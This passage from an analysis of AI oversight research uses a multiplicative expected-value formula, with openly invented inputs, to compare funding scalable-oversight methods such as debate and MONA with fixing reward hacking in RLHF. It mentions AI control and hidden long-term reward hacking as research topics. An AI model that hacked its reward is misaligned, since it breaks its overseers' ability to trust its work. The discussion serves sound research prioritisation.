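Coefficient Giving also wrote that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the opportunity cost of oversight research is mostly researchers' time. If a $1 million debate project were cancelled, its funder might not find another good team to support, but the researchers could move to other work straight away if they had the skills for it. Money still has some alternative use, because Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting good proposals.

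### A simple comparison

Without a published estimate, the best we can do is to break the question into parts. The sceptics' inequality used p for the chance that research leads a lab to adopt a method it would otherwise have lacked. That chance has three components:

value of the research = chance of need × chance of transfer × chance of adoption × benefit

Need means human raters fall behind on work that no program can check. Transfer means the method works on frontier models. Adoption means a lab then uses the method in production training because of the research. The benefit is what that use would be worth.

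In an example with invented inputs, the chance of need is 0.6 and the other two chances are 0.3 each. Their product is 0.054, so the benefit must be about 18.5 times the value of the alternative for the research to break even. If the chance of adoption rises to 0.9, the product is 0.162 and the required multiple falls to about 6.2.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, halving any one of them doubles the benefit required. The input with the widest plausible range, measured as a ratio, therefore matters most. The next table varies one input at a time. Its ranges are also invented, though they roughly follow the disagreements in earlier sections.

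| Input | Low value | Benefit needed | High value | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.3 | 37 times | 0.9 | 12 times |
| Transfer | 0.1 | 56 times | 0.6 | 9 times |
| Adoption | 0.03 | 185 times | 0.9 | 6 times |

The chance of adoption has the widest range because people mean different things by "adoption". A chance of 0.03 might be reasonable for training a released model with a full debate protocol, and 0.9 for using at least one idea from the research. But an idea is usually worth much less than a working protocol, so combining the 0.9 chance with the high benefit of adopting debate would be a mistake.

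A better estimate counts each degree of adoption separately. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a lab adopts the whole protocol, worth 100 times the alternative, a 30% chance that it adopts only a component, worth 15 times, and a 40% chance that it takes only an idea, worth 3 times. The average benefit is 3 + 4.5 + 1.2 = 8.7 times the alternative. After multiplying by the chances of need and transfer (0.6 × 0.3), the research is worth about 1.6 times the alternative. More than half of that value comes from the adoption of components.

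The chance that labs will use a method overstates the effect of the research if they might have developed the method themselves. If labs are 90% likely to use a method but would have had it anyway in two thirds of those cases, the chance that they adopt it because of the research is 30%.

Estimates of the benefit could vary more than estimates of any of the probabilities, because the benefit has no upper limit. Somebody who thinks better oversight could prevent a catastrophe might value it thousands of times more than a routine fix for reward hacking. Enormous benefits can justify almost any research, even research with a tiny chance of success, so the comparison should also include the possibility that a fix for reward hacking could prevent a catastrophe.

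### What the formula leaves out

The three chances depend on one another. Labs are more likely to adopt a method when they need it and have seen it work. If the chance of adoption in those circumstances is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the benefit only has to be about 9 times the alternative's value. But oversight is most necessary when models are far more capable than their judges, which is also when methods are most likely to fail. Halving the chance of transfer for this reason would bring the required benefit back to 18.5 times the alternative's value. Each chance should be estimated assuming that the earlier conditions hold, which is difficult because nobody has observed those conditions.

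The comparison is fair only if it also accounts for the chance that the alternative fails. It's easy to discount a debate method for uncertainty while assuming that a fix for reward hacking will succeed. Suppose the fix has an 80% chance of working on a frontier model and a 50% chance of getting into production, and there is a 30% chance that the lab wouldn't have made it soon anyway. Multiplying these gives 0.12. With the original 0.054 for oversight, a successful oversight method would need to be worth only about 2.2 times as much as a successful fix for the two to have equal expected value.

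Returns also diminish as a field grows, because the first researchers take the most promising projects, so the relevant comparison is between adding one person to each field. Suppose that every doubling of a field adds the same value and that both problems matter equally. One more person in an oversight field of 60 would then add about eight times as much as one more in lab post-training, which has roughly 500 people. If oversight grew to 120 people, the advantage would fall to about four times. This example probably overstates the advantage of oversight research, because many of the 500 don't compete for the same safety projects. A very small field may also have too few people to run a large experiment, in which case adding researchers could at first increase the value of each one.

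Researcher training that both options provide doesn't change the difference in value between them, but it can make the loss look smaller. If oversight research is worth 1 unit and the alternative 5, adding 4 units of training to each gives 5 and 9. The loss is still 4 units, but oversight research is now worth more than half as much as the alternative instead of a fifth.

Treating the two options as separate is a simplification. Resolution says it is combining several lines of research in one organisation partly because it expects them to interact. A theorist's result about debate might help somebody else design a better grader for ordinary RLHF, but the formula would not count that as a benefit of oversight research. The formula also never produces a negative value, so it excludes the possibility that publishing a weak method makes labs or governments overconfident.

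### The inputs a sceptic and a defender would choose

The sceptics disagree about which input is low. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, debated scalable oversight with Irving at a conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky expected superalignment to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the chance of transfer to superintelligent systems in the formula is near zero. But his view gives little support to the sceptics' alternative, better RLHF, because that would presumably fail on those systems too.

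Joe Collman, who has worked on debate, doesn't expect research on it or on scalable oversight in general to reduce existential risk from AI much, though he says he may be wrong. A participant in the discussion under Open Philanthropy's call doubted the need for MONA, a method meant to prevent hidden long-term reward hacking. He guessed that the AI systems labs first use to speed up safety research many times over won't have this problem. He would rather have labs spend their safety budget on measures such as AI control, unless somebody found decent evidence of the problem or made MONA very cheap.

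A defender of the research could cite Irving as evidence that labs will adopt it. In an interview with Tom Reed, he guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan for superintelligence by combining training a model's character with some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Irving has worked at labs, but he also leads an organisation with a stake in the answer. And "some version" of oversight could mean anything from full debate to a slightly better AI grader.

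The following invented inputs represent the views of a fairly firm sceptic and a fairly hopeful defender. The benefit is again expressed as a multiple of the alternative's value.

| Input | Sceptic | Defender | Sceptic's result with the defender's figure | Defender's result with the sceptic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Transfer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Adoption | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1 |
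| Benefit | 20 | 50 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Using their own inputs throughout, the sceptic values oversight research at 0.04 times the alternative and the defender values it at 8 times. No single input differs by more than a factor of eight, but the differences multiply to a factor of 200.

Adoption matters most to both the defender and the sceptic. If the defender accepted the sceptic's figure for adoption, the research would only just break even, but accepting any other single figure would still leave it worthwhile. No single change would bring the sceptic's result up to 1, and the only pair that would is transfer and adoption, which gives 1.6. To persuade this sceptic, an outside team would have to show that its method works on a large model and that a lab is likely to use it. Experiments like Google DeepMind's debate training can provide evidence that a method works, but evidence that a lab will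 use it has to come mostly from labs.
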